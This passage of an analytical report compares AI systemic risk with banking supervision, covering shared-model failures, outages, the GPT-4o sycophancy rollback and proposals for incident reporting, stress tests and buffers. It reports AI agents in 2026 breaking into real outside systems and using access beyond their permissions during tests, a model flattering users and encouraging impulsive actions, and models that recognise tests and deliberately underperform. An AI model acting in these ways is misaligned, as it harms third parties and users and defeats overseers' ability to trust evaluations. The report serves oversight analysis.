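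The European advisers tried to be more systematic. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) listed 11 existing features of AI and two hypothetical ones, and asked which of five sources of systemic risk each feature could make worse. Their report has the same title as Meng and Chen's paper, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They judged that the use of similar models could add to four of the five sources, including common exposures and leverage. They matched features to risks by argument, without trying to measure the size of any effect, and called their list speculative. Their figures on banks' use of AI came from a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, which they acknowledged was out of date.

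They also pointed out that uniformity in finance is older than AI. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies sell more than half of all financial risk management systems. Goodhart and Wagner had made a similar complaint about "best practice". A bank that replaces a standard industry model with a popular AI model may therefore not become any more like its rivals.

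### Dependence on a few providers

An outage at an AI provider would affect all the firms that use its model, even if they use it for unrelated work such as detecting fraud and summarising company reports. ECB economists made this point in a paper of 18 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. They added that a bank is also exposed to AI through its borrowers, whose businesses AI may change.

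The paper cites Eurostat's finding that about 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. This shows how fast AI is spreading, but a supervisor would also need to know which provider each firm uses and what would stop if that provider failed. The economists called for better data on AI use. Evidence on market shares is also thin. Cecchetti and colleagues cited an estimate from a blog post that ChatGPT had over 60% of generative AI subscriptions.

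The best evidence that one supplier can disrupt many firms is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled millions of Windows computers, and some banking and payment services went down for a time. The Financial Policy Committee thought an outage at a widely used AI provider could similarly prevent firms from making urgent payments if they relied on AI for this. It also noted that open-source models might stop the market from becoming too concentrated.

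### Cyberattacks on many firms

By July 2026 the committee regarded cyberattacks as the most immediate danger from advanced AI, and test results supported this view. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a difficult software-analysis task in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The latest models were also the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks. Nobody was defending those networks, so the tests don't show that a model could reliably break into a well-protected bank. The committee warned firms not to assume that this limit would last.

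Evidence also comes from real software. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. By late May, Anthropic had used one model to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

Finding weaknesses helps defenders, but installing many updates to fix them is also risky. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 1,000 causes an outage. A bank that installs 100 updates a month would have an outage about every ten months. If it had to install 2,000 a month, it would have about two outages a month, even if nobody attacked it, and less time to test each update.

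The committee outlined three scenarios. In the best, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but the constant updates strain firms, and many come to rely on a handful of AI providers for defence. In the middle scenario, large banks protect themselves well, but attackers reach them through smaller suppliers that many firms share, or through telecoms and energy companies. A supplier that shuts down as a precaution could do similar harm. In the worst, known weaknesses accumulate faster than firms can fix them, and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms at once. The committee noted that the IMF had also recently stressed the danger from shared suppliers.

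In most of these cases, the banks share ordinary software and the attacker is the one using AI. The authorities' strongest evidence would therefore apply even if no bank used AI, and is not about a fault in a shared AI model.

### A simulated run on a fund

Researchers have turned to simulations because there is little evidence from real markets. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would look at herding. In one project, the Bank and the BIS are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios.

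*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, already reports an experiment of this kind. The ECB published it in May 2026 as a working paper, which doesn't represent the bank's views. In the experiment, AI models act as investors who hold shares in a fund and must decide whether to withdraw early or stay. If others withdraw, the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them, and those who stay bear the loss.

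In an invented version, ten investors have each put in 1, and the fund must sell assets worth 1.05 to pay out 1. An investor who leaves gets 1, or slightly less if everyone leaves. What an investor gets by staying depends on how well the fund's assets do and on what the others decide:

| Final value of each 1 of assets | Staying, if nobody else leaves | Staying, if all nine others leave | Best choice |
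|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Leave |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.61 | Whatever the others do |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | Stay |

The middle row has the same logic as a bank run. Theory predicts that either everyone stays or everyone leaves, but not which.

The experiment compared two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error already common in automated trading. The investor keeps an estimate of what each choice pays and adjusts it after each round. In its simplest form, the rule is:

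**new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)**

The other kind was a large language model, which reads a description of the situation and reasons about what to do. The researchers then varied whether the fund's investment could default and whether the investors could see its true prospects:

| | Q-learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No default risk, prospects visible | All stay above a certain level of prospects and all leave below it | Agree when prospects are clearly good or bad, but split in between |
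| Default risk added | Leave too often, even when prospects are good | Hardly change |
| Each sees a slightly different estimate of the prospects | Some keep leaving when it would be better for all to stay | Mostly agree, close to what theory predicts |

Default risk misled the Q-learning investors because they learned too much from bad luck. In theory it should make no difference, because investors in the model care only about the average return. Suppose staying pays 1.22 in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the tenth, an average of about 1.1. After a long run of good rounds, the investor's estimate is 1.22. If the learning rate is 0.2, one default cuts it to 0.98. Leaving pays 1, so the investor now leaves. While it keeps leaving, it learns nothing more about the payoff from staying, so only an occasional random experiment could correct the mistake. Anand and colleagues call this the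 "hot stove effect".

In tests, language models with identical instructions still formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so using the same model didn't make them all act alike. They became more alike when each had slightly different information, so a supervisor can't assume that firms with different data will behave differently.

The investors in the experiment acted without human oversight in a highly simplified fund, and the researchers compared them with economic theory instead of real people, so the experiment can't show whether AI would cause more runs than human investors do. The researchers also inferred the language models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how the models reached their decisions.

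*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) compared language models with people by repeating classic experiments on herding among traders. The models relied more on their own information and less on market trends than human traders had. That is reassuring about copying, but models that don't copy each other's trades can still make the same mistake if they misinterpret the same news.

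### Legal powers over suppliers

Cecchetti and colleagues noted that AI itself lies outside the regulatory perimeter for finance. A supervisor can question a bank about the model it uses, but usually has no authority over the company that trained it. Britain and the EU have passed laws that extend the perimeter to some technology suppliers.

Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it and give it directions. They published the rules in November 2024. The Financial Policy Committee thought some suppliers of AI models might eventually qualify, but the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers when the Treasury Committee criticised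 the authorities in January 2026. In July 2026 the Financial Policy Committee was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

The EU has moved faster. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and that November the European supervisory authorities published a first list of 19 critical suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, but the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, are. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using its service.

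Both laws are mainly about keeping services running and secure. On a plain reading, they deal unevenly with the four kinds of event described in the previous section:

| Event | Reach of the rules for critical suppliers |
|---|---|
| Outage | Covered, as this is their main purpose |
| Attack | Covered if it compromises the supplier's systems, but less clearly if it only tricks the model into bad answers |
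| Update | They cover how a supplier manages changes, but perhaps not a new version that runs smoothly and judges loans slightly worse |
| Fault from the start | Probably not covered if the service is available and secure |

Responsibility for a model's behaviour currently falls mainly on the bank that uses it, though a regulator might argue that persistent wrong answers are a failure in the quality of the service. British rules require banks to manage the risks of their models and allow regulators to hold individual senior managers to account. This works best when a bank understands its model, but about half of the firms in the 2024 survey only partly understood theirs. Banks also have no duty to find out whether their competitors' models have the same faults, even if they test their own thoroughly.

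Cecchetti and colleagues proposed labels showing where a financial product uses AI, and rules to make AI providers and users bear some of the risk they create. The Financial Policy Committee acknowledged in 2025 that heavier reliance on common models might require "different forms of oversight", but did not specify them.

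## What deployers, providers and supervisors can each see

A new supervisor is worth having only if it could see something that a model's deployers and provider can't. Deployers know how the model performs in their own work. The provider knows the model and has records from many customers, so it might be able to oversee shared risks alone.

### Safety cases and banks' own risk assessments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a hospital writes one for a model that summarises patients' notes. Staff tried the model on 2,000 old notes and found 10 serious errors. Doctors who checked the summaries caught 9 of them, so about one summary in 2,000 would mislead a doctor. The hospital plans for doctors to read the notes themselves if the model stops working, and to send new patients to the hospital across town if that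 takes too long.

Two hospitals that use the same AI model may each plan to send patients to the other if the model fails. Each hospital's safety case is sound on its own, but the two plans can't both work during an outage. A bank's risk assessment has the same gap if it assumes that no other bank will be selling assets when the bank needs cash.

A hospital could ask a neighbouring hospital about its use of the model, but it couldn't ask every user, and the provider may well treat its customer list as confidential. Collecting a thousand safety cases and checking each one wouldn't help much either, because they would give separate error rates but not the correlation between failures.

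### Who can observe each kind of failure

Suppose a fault causes one wrong answer in 10,000, and 1,000 deployers each use the model 2,000 times a month. Each deployer gets a wrong answer from the fault about once every five months on average. If an update makes the fault four times as common, that rises to a little less than once a month, but a deployer could easily see one error in the month before the update and none in the month after. Across all the deployers, errors rise from about 200 a month to 800, which anyone with the total would notice.

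The provider has records of the model's answers but may not know which were wrong. It could find that the model had named a certain drug thousands of times, but only the doctors would know when a patient was taking a different one. Counting the wrong answers therefore requires combining the provider's records with what deployers know.

The last column of this table assumes a supervisor with the power to question deployers and several providers:

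| Event | Deployer | Provider | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault from the start | Its own errors, if staff check, but often too few to show a pattern | Similar answers across its customers, but often not which were wrong | Reports of harm from many deployers, and whether rival models have the same fault |
| Attack | Strange behaviour in its own product | The same trick used against many of its customers | The same trick used against several providers' models |
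| Update | A change in its own test results, if it tests again | What changed, when and for whom | Which essential services changed version on the same day |
| Outage | Its own lost service, and whether staff can manage without it | Which customers lost service, but often not what they used it for | Which essential services stopped together, and whether their backup plans conflict |
| Failure of a supplier that providers share | Usually nothing | Its own dealings with the supplier | Which providers use the supplier |

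### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows the strengths and limits of what a provider can see. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

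OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It went ahead because the users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a weak check on flattery, since people often enjoy being flattered.

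OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then watched how people used the model and read their feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Someone who found ChatGPT oddly flattering had no easy way to learn that the model had changed for everyone, because OpenAI had not actively announced the update and its release notes gave few details. OpenAI could compare reactions from all its users and reverse the change for all of them in a day, which no individual user could have done.

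But OpenAI was also the deployer of ChatGPT, so users complained to it directly. When a hospital uses a model inside its own software, doctors will probably complain to the hospital or the software company first. Excessive flattery is also easy to notice, whereas a small increase in misread abbreviations might not produce enough complaints in a weekend for anyone to see a pattern.

### Gaps in the provider's records

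A provider can see how people use its own models, but not its rivals'. If three providers' models all misread the same abbreviation, each provider would see only its own share of the errors. The EU AI Act may not fill this gap. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who think the Act's concepts of risk, including "systemic risk", mostly fall short of a macro-level view.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to send the developer any records. The developer then can't tell how many hospitals are running copies, and can't replace a faulty version for them the way OpenAI did for ChatGPT's users.

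Other records may no longer exist. A hospital has good reason to insist that the provider delete patients' notes soon after the model has processed them. If someone discovers the misread abbreviation a year later, the provider can't search those notes to find out who else it affected.

### Detection delays in 2026

Even when a provider has the records, someone has to notice what they contain. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into several outside systems. Two of the cases have well-documented dates. One involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the other a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance:

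| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents broke in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| The victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July, and made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned | 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

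The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when the two security teams made contact. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a software developer's blog post, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that its own agents were responsible.

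OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating with others and agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the tests could continue. On 5 July the company began investigating a related security problem. The people in charge didn't know the agents had been communicating on this scale, so they fixed the faults they had found and testing resumed. Some people in the company had the information, but it had not reached those who needed it, much like the Credit Suisse analyst's warning about Archegos.

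The Medicare breach took far longer to come to light. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs. About four weeks later, and 83 days after the breach, it told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

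These agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, which the company may watch more closely. But the agents were OpenAI's own, so no customer's confidentiality prevented it from reading their records. A fault in a hospital's summaries would probably be harder to find.

A provider also has some control over what outsiders can check. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The signs from May and June were therefore outside the reviewers' task, although OpenAI disclosed them in its own report. A provider may have good reasons to limit a review, such as speed or security, but it could also lose customers if a review found that it had ignored warnings.

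### A tester shared by four providers

The company Irregular runs security tests for AI developers. In a typical test, a model tries to break into a fictional company on a simulated network. During such tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three incidents the company disclosed in July involved Irregular's test environment. A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told its models that it wasn't. Meta blamed a similar mistake by Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Willison (2026) noted that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran.

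The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed until OpenAI revealed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its past test runs. It had found all three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its findings had not noticed either. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models in the same environment.

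Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each described a test in which the invented target happened to share its name with a real company or website, and the model attacked the real one. They did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether the three models broke into the same company. A supervisor that received all three full reports could check in minutes.

No provider could have seen from its own records that its rivals had the same problem. Irregular was best placed to see that the problem was shared, but according to Anthropic, Irregular hadn't known that the environment was connected to the internet. Irregular told Semafor that no model had escaped from a sealed environment and that it had no open issues (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). It later published findings from its own investigation, but The Record reported that these did not include the total number of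 incidents.

The Next Web (2026) called the arrangement a single point of failure. That fairly describes these tests, although the article also listed the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says was separate. The misconfiguration doesn't prove that Irregular measured the models incorrectly. But a hospital's safety case may rely on the provider's own security tests, and a hospital that switches to a rival provider for extra safety may still rely on the same tester. Sharing a tester also has an advantage, since Irregular could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

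### The case against a supervisor's view

Collecting data is expensive, and Europe's swap reports still have gaps after more than a decade. A swap at least has an amount, an interest rate and an end date to report, while it is much less clear what a hospital should report about an AI-generated summary. Hacker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which other scholars call the convergence problem. Engineers, lawyers and social scientists can model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and a regulator has no principled way to reconcile their models.

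Central records can also be dangerous, because they might contain patients' notes or companies' secrets. Even a list of which hospitals and power companies use which model would help an attacker choose the most damaging target. A supervisor could reduce the risk to confidential information by collecting totals instead of documents, but it could seldom tell from totals why a model went wrong.

Public bodies may also know less about the models than the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample. On 28 July 2026, three days into one of its own tests, the institute detected unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the limits of the test. In one, OpenAI's model used a credential that the other company's agent had left in public, and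 neither company's records alone would have contained the full sequence of events.

But the institute had helped to cause the problem by giving the agents internet access without telling them clearly how they could use it. Tracking thousands of deployers is also a different job from testing a few models. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the skills and the information but were still slow to act. In the Medicare case, Services Australia didn't open OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

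Incident reports from deployers could be an easier substitute. If the 1,000 deployers in the example reported only one error in ten, reports would still rise from about 20 a month to 80 after the update, and whoever collected them would notice without access to the provider's records. The reports would have to name the model and its version, but deployers wouldn't need to report every error.

Some of this can happen without a supervisor. By 10 August, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, had linked the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Irregular. The entry left out Google's incidents from May because the company had not yet confirmed them. Voluntary disclosure also prompted Anthropic's search, which found incidents that might otherwise have stayed unknown.

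But reporting works only for failures that somebody notices. Hugging Face detected the agents on its systems, but Services Australia and the two victims Anthropic reached did not. Reports also come too late for a failure that happens rarely and hits everyone at once. The two hospitals in the earlier example have no incident to report until the first long outage. A supervisor would have to ask both of them before then to learn that each plans to send its patients to the other.

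## Which banking tools could carry over to AI

Finding out that two hospitals' backup plans conflict helps only if someone then gets them changed. Before 2008, bank supervisors often had warnings but no procedure for acting on them. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that AI has the same gap and proposes filling it with tools adapted from post-crisis banking rules.

This proposal compares AI laboratories to banks. It covers the systems that laboratories run internally for research, testing and production, because these are often the most capable versions and most regulation applies only once a company releases a product. The danger it addresses is that several laboratories develop the same weakness at once. The other comparison treats deployers, such as hospitals, as the banks and a model as their shared asset, and a tool that works for laboratories may not work for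 deployers. The proposed system would not cover a hospital that uses a released model, though Mehta suggests adding released models later.

### From a report to a response

Suppose a contractor finds a jailbreak, a trick that makes an AI system ignore its restrictions, in one laboratory's internal coding agent. Under Mehta's proposal:

1. The contractor sends a report to a government coordinator. The report explains where the agent runs, how the trick works and how well the laboratory protects the system. Laboratory staff, independent researchers and government testers could also send reports.
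2. The coordinator ranks the report by severity and checks whether the same trick has worked at other laboratories.
3. The coordinator passes the report to a working group. There are four, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI, and the theft or sabotage of models.
4. The group follows a plan agreed in advance, such as cutting the agent off from the network. It refers extreme cases to the National Security Council.

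The working groups would include government evaluators, outside experts and some laboratory staff, who would step aside when a case involved their own employer. Each group would know before an incident that it had to respond. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. Neither can currently require anyone to report an AI incident, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot, and a laboratory could avoid a working group's scrutiny by not joining.

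### Compute, autonomy and reach

The proposal also imposes stricter safety requirements on riskier systems. It estimates how much damage a system could do with this formula:

**effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Training compute is the number of operations it took to train the model. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Mehta's example is an invented research agent with about 400 users at one laboratory. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has broad access to tools but can't release code by itself, so it scores 0.70 for autonomy. It has few users, but it can write to a system that feeds the company's products, so it scores 0.15 for reach:

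3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The laboratory has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so the true figures could be as high as 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The coordinator uses these higher figures, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier starts. The agent falls into that tier only because of the uncertainty, which gives laboratories a reason to disclose more.

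The strictest tier also requires 1,000 hours of testing. An hour counts for less if the tester depends on the laboratory or has limited access to the model:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

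The agent also scores 0.62 on a test of whether its safe behaviour holds up under pressure, below the required 0.75. The laboratory must therefore block the agent's access to the product system until an independent audit, restrict its network access, stop giving it new users or tools, and arrange more outside testing. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative.

The formula shares a weakness with the Basel score for large banks. If every laboratory's systems become more autonomous together, their autonomy scores stay the same. If only the leading system became twice as autonomous, the example agent's score would halve, although it could still do as much harm. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage, and would also watch for systems that cross fixed danger thresholds in tests. But Hacker and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for a similar feature. The Act ties its strictest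 duties to the most advanced models, so an older model can lose that status when better ones appear, even if its use hasn't changed.

### Reporting

Reports from banks let a supervisor add up exposures that no single bank can see. Mehta's coordinator would look for what laboratories have in common, such as training data, cloud suppliers, test suites and software tools. Such reports could reveal links like Irregular, the security tester that four AI developers shared. For financial firms, Meng and Chen propose a standard form listing each model's design, training data and known faults, and how often staff override it. The EU AI Act already requires providers of models with "systemic risk", which has its own legal meaning in the Act, to evaluate their models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents.

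AI reports are harder to add up than bank reports. Ten bank claims of 2.5 each on one insurer total 25, but ten reports of jailbreaks don't add up to an amount of harm. A supervisor can still count how many laboratories or hospitals have the same fault. Mehta concedes that nobody can yet measure how closely AI laboratories are connected, and that supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could measure connections between banks. Hospitals could start by reporting simpler facts, such as which model and version they use, what they use it for, and what they would do without it.

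### Stress tests

Mehta adapts six banking tools but not the stress test, in which every bank faces the same scenario. The proposal does include exercises in which teams act out a theft or an attack, mainly to measure how quickly people respond.

Meng and Chen do propose a stress test, for financial markets. Supervisors would give all firms' AI models the same misleading signal, measure how similar the models are, and include the effects of the resulting trades. They would also track an AI monoculture index:

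**index = share of investors using AI × correlation of their signals × feedback from predictions to values**

With Meng and Chen's estimates of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, the index is about 0.12. The first two estimates are both based on how similar investors' holdings and returns were, so the index may count the same similarity twice. The index also doesn't work outside markets. A model's summary of a patient's notes doesn't move a price, so the feedback and the index are both zero, even if every hospital uses the same faulty model.

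The stress test itself carries over better. Suppose a supervisor tells 20 hospitals that their shared model will be unavailable for three days. Each plans to send ten patients a day elsewhere, 200 in total, but nearby hospitals that don't use the model have room for only 60. The supervisor can discover this shortfall without knowing how likely an outage is or how strongly failures are correlated.

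A scenario in which the AI gives wrong answers is harder to run. A bank can estimate its losses from a 30% fall in house prices, but a hospital can't estimate the harm from a fault that nobody has found. The hospital could insert errors into practice cases and count how many its doctors catch. Meng and Chen suggest a similar check for finance, regularly testing whether staff can still overrule the AI.

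### Buffers

Mehta's "safety buffers" are restrictions such as network isolation, slower deployment and extra audits, whereas banks' buffers consist of capital. Officials would tighten the restrictions when AI capabilities rose quickly across the industry and relax them when progress slowed. They would follow recent growth in the leading laboratories' combined compute-at-risk, together with test results, but could depart from this guide, as bank regulators can depart from the credit-to-GDP gap when setting capital buffers. Officials would measure growth in compute-at-risk over weeks or a few quarters, because AI changes much faster than credit.

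These restrictions may prevent harm, but they don't absorb it the way capital absorbs losses. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why AI has no equivalent of capital. Harms have no common unit, so nobody can add a leaked medical record to a failed payment. Protections aren't interchangeable either, since a company can't use its reviewers' time to reverse a payment. And some harm is irreversible, so no reserve can repair it.

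Insurance can compensate some victims, but it is a limited substitute because, under present law, courts are unlikely to hold AI developers liable for many harms that arise from several AI systems together. It is hard to prove who caused such harms, and making developers hold more money would do little to change that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also finds little evidence that the major developers would be too poor to pay damages.

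### Surcharges

Globally important banks face a capital surcharge, and Mehta would similarly put stricter requirements on "systemically important" laboratories, identified by their capabilities, computing power and how many other systems depend on them. Measuring that dependence requires data on who uses which model, which the internal reports wouldn't provide.

Meng and Chen would make financial firms hold more capital if their AI models are highly correlated with others, instead of basing the requirement on size. This addresses the risk of a shared model more directly. But a firm can't tell how similar its model is to its rivals' secret ones, whereas a bank can calculate what would lower its Basel score. A firm could also reduce the correlation by using a worse model, since random errors would make it less like the others.

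### Shutdown plans and repairs

Large banks must plan for their own orderly failure. Mehta wants AI laboratories to plan how they would interrupt or retire a dangerous model, partly because writing the plan would reveal hidden dependencies. Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause, but the company replaced them in 2026 with roadmaps and risk reports. Mehta takes this change as a reason to require formal plans.

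Shutting down an internal research agent mainly affects the laboratory, but shutting down a model that a thousand hospitals use causes the outage they fear. A shutdown plan for a widely used model would therefore have to keep an older version running or give deployers time to switch. It would also need testing, since Credit Suisse's plan had received the highest rating and the authorities still chose a different rescue.

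A provider can replace a faulty model in every deployment it hosts, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT in about a day, whereas nobody could have repaired every bank's mortgage securities overnight in 2007. A shared fault in a hosted model may therefore do much less damage than a shared loss at banks. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and a repair can't undo harm already done or reach copies that deployers run themselves.

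### Differences between laboratories and banks

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison fails in several other ways. A bank's assets must equal its funding, so an auditor can check one side of the balance sheet against the other, but there is no equivalent check on an AI system's capabilities or safety. Banks' lenders also continually adjust what they charge for risk, and nobody does this for an AI lab. The lack of a market price for risk may matter less than the lack of a balance sheet, because market prices gave no warning before the last crisis.

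AI also has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. If an AI system with harmful goals spread beyond its developer's control, no institution could step in as central banks did in 2020 and 2022. Precautions therefore matter more than in banking, even though supervisors have less reliable evidence to base them on.

### Monitoring or limiting shared dependence

Mehta relies on watching for danger and tightening controls as it grows, whereas Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting dependence on a shared model before danger appears.

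In one of their illustrations, AI agents take a catastrophic and irreversible action 1% of the time in normal conditions, but 50% of the time if a shock hits their shared model. The shock has a 3% chance. In the worst 5% of cases, the average share of agents that take the action is:

(3 × 50% + 2 × 1%) / 5 = 30.4%

Checking the agents' actions afterwards doesn't lower this figure. It falls to 15.7% if only half of the agents are exposed to the shock, or if all of them are exposed but a restriction blocks half of the extra harmful actions. The theorem therefore supports removing dangerous permissions as well as limiting dependence. Some of Mehta's controls do remove permissions, such as blocking the research agent's access to the product system. The disagreement is about timing, because Mehta would often impose such a restriction only after a measurement showed it was needed, and the measurement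 might miss the danger.

Nagaraj and Lee's result also depends on what counts as monitoring. They count it as prevention when a doctor must approve a decision before it takes effect, so the claim that only prevention works is partly true by definition.

They also count a staged update, which goes to a few users first, as a way of limiting exposure. But staging protects the remaining users only if monitoring catches the fault in time. It should work against a bad update that causes obvious errors, but it would do little against an attacker who waits for the full release or a fault too rare to appear among the first users.

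Their formula further assumes that agents moved off the shared model have no shocks of their own. Other models have faults too. Suppose the agents are divided equally among models that each have a separate 3% chance of a shock, with the other figures unchanged:

| Number of models | Average share of agents taking the action in the worst 5% of cases | Chance that half of all agents take it |
|---|---|---|
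| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost zero |

Adding a second model lowers the average much less than the formula suggests, because shocks come almost twice as often. But it nearly eliminates the outcome in which half of all agents act at once. This matters most where deployers rely on one another as backup. The benefit is smaller if the models share faults, as the studies described earlier suggest some language models do.

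Using different models also doesn't remove the risk that agents will influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents follow each other more closely under stress, they can fail together without sharing a model. Nagaraj and Lee assume that stress has this effect and suggest experiments to test it. Separating agents into more groups reduces the excess risk slowly, and in their example about a fifth remains with 16 groups.

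### The cost of forcing diversity

Meng and Chen tentatively suggest a maximum correlation of 0.5 between AI models at systemically important financial institutions. They calculate that cutting the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3, with a matching change in how many investors use AI, would reduce the amplification of extreme losses from 52% to 8% with little effect on performance. But in their simulated market, a limit of 0.5 helped only modestly, while a limit on how far investors could depend on AI reduced volatility by 26%. These results come from models of share trading, so they are weak evidence of how much performance would be lost in other fields.

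Making some users switch models could do a lot of harm where one model is clearly better. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each produce 2,000 summaries a month. The best model misleads a doctor once in 2,000 summaries, and the next best once in 1,000. If a rule moves half of the hospitals from the best model to the next best, misleading summaries rise from 1,000 a month to 1,500. Patients would be exposed to the extra 500 every month in return for protection against a joint failure that may never happen. Hospitals could avoid this increase by keeping the second model only as a backup, but that would protect them from outages and not from unnoticed errors.

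### Gaming, capture, state abuse and false assurance

AI laboratories might improve their scores without becoming safer, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed its assumptions about deposits. Mehta considers this the most important structural weakness and borrows a remedy from banking. Under the latest international rules, a bank that uses its own models to calculate risk-weighted assets must report at least 72.5% of the figure a standard method gives. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must report 72.5.

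Laboratories would similarly publish a standard score alongside their own, and outside auditors could check how they scored autonomy and reach. This should help with the compute-at-risk formula, but less with the behaviour test because, as Mehta notes, some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

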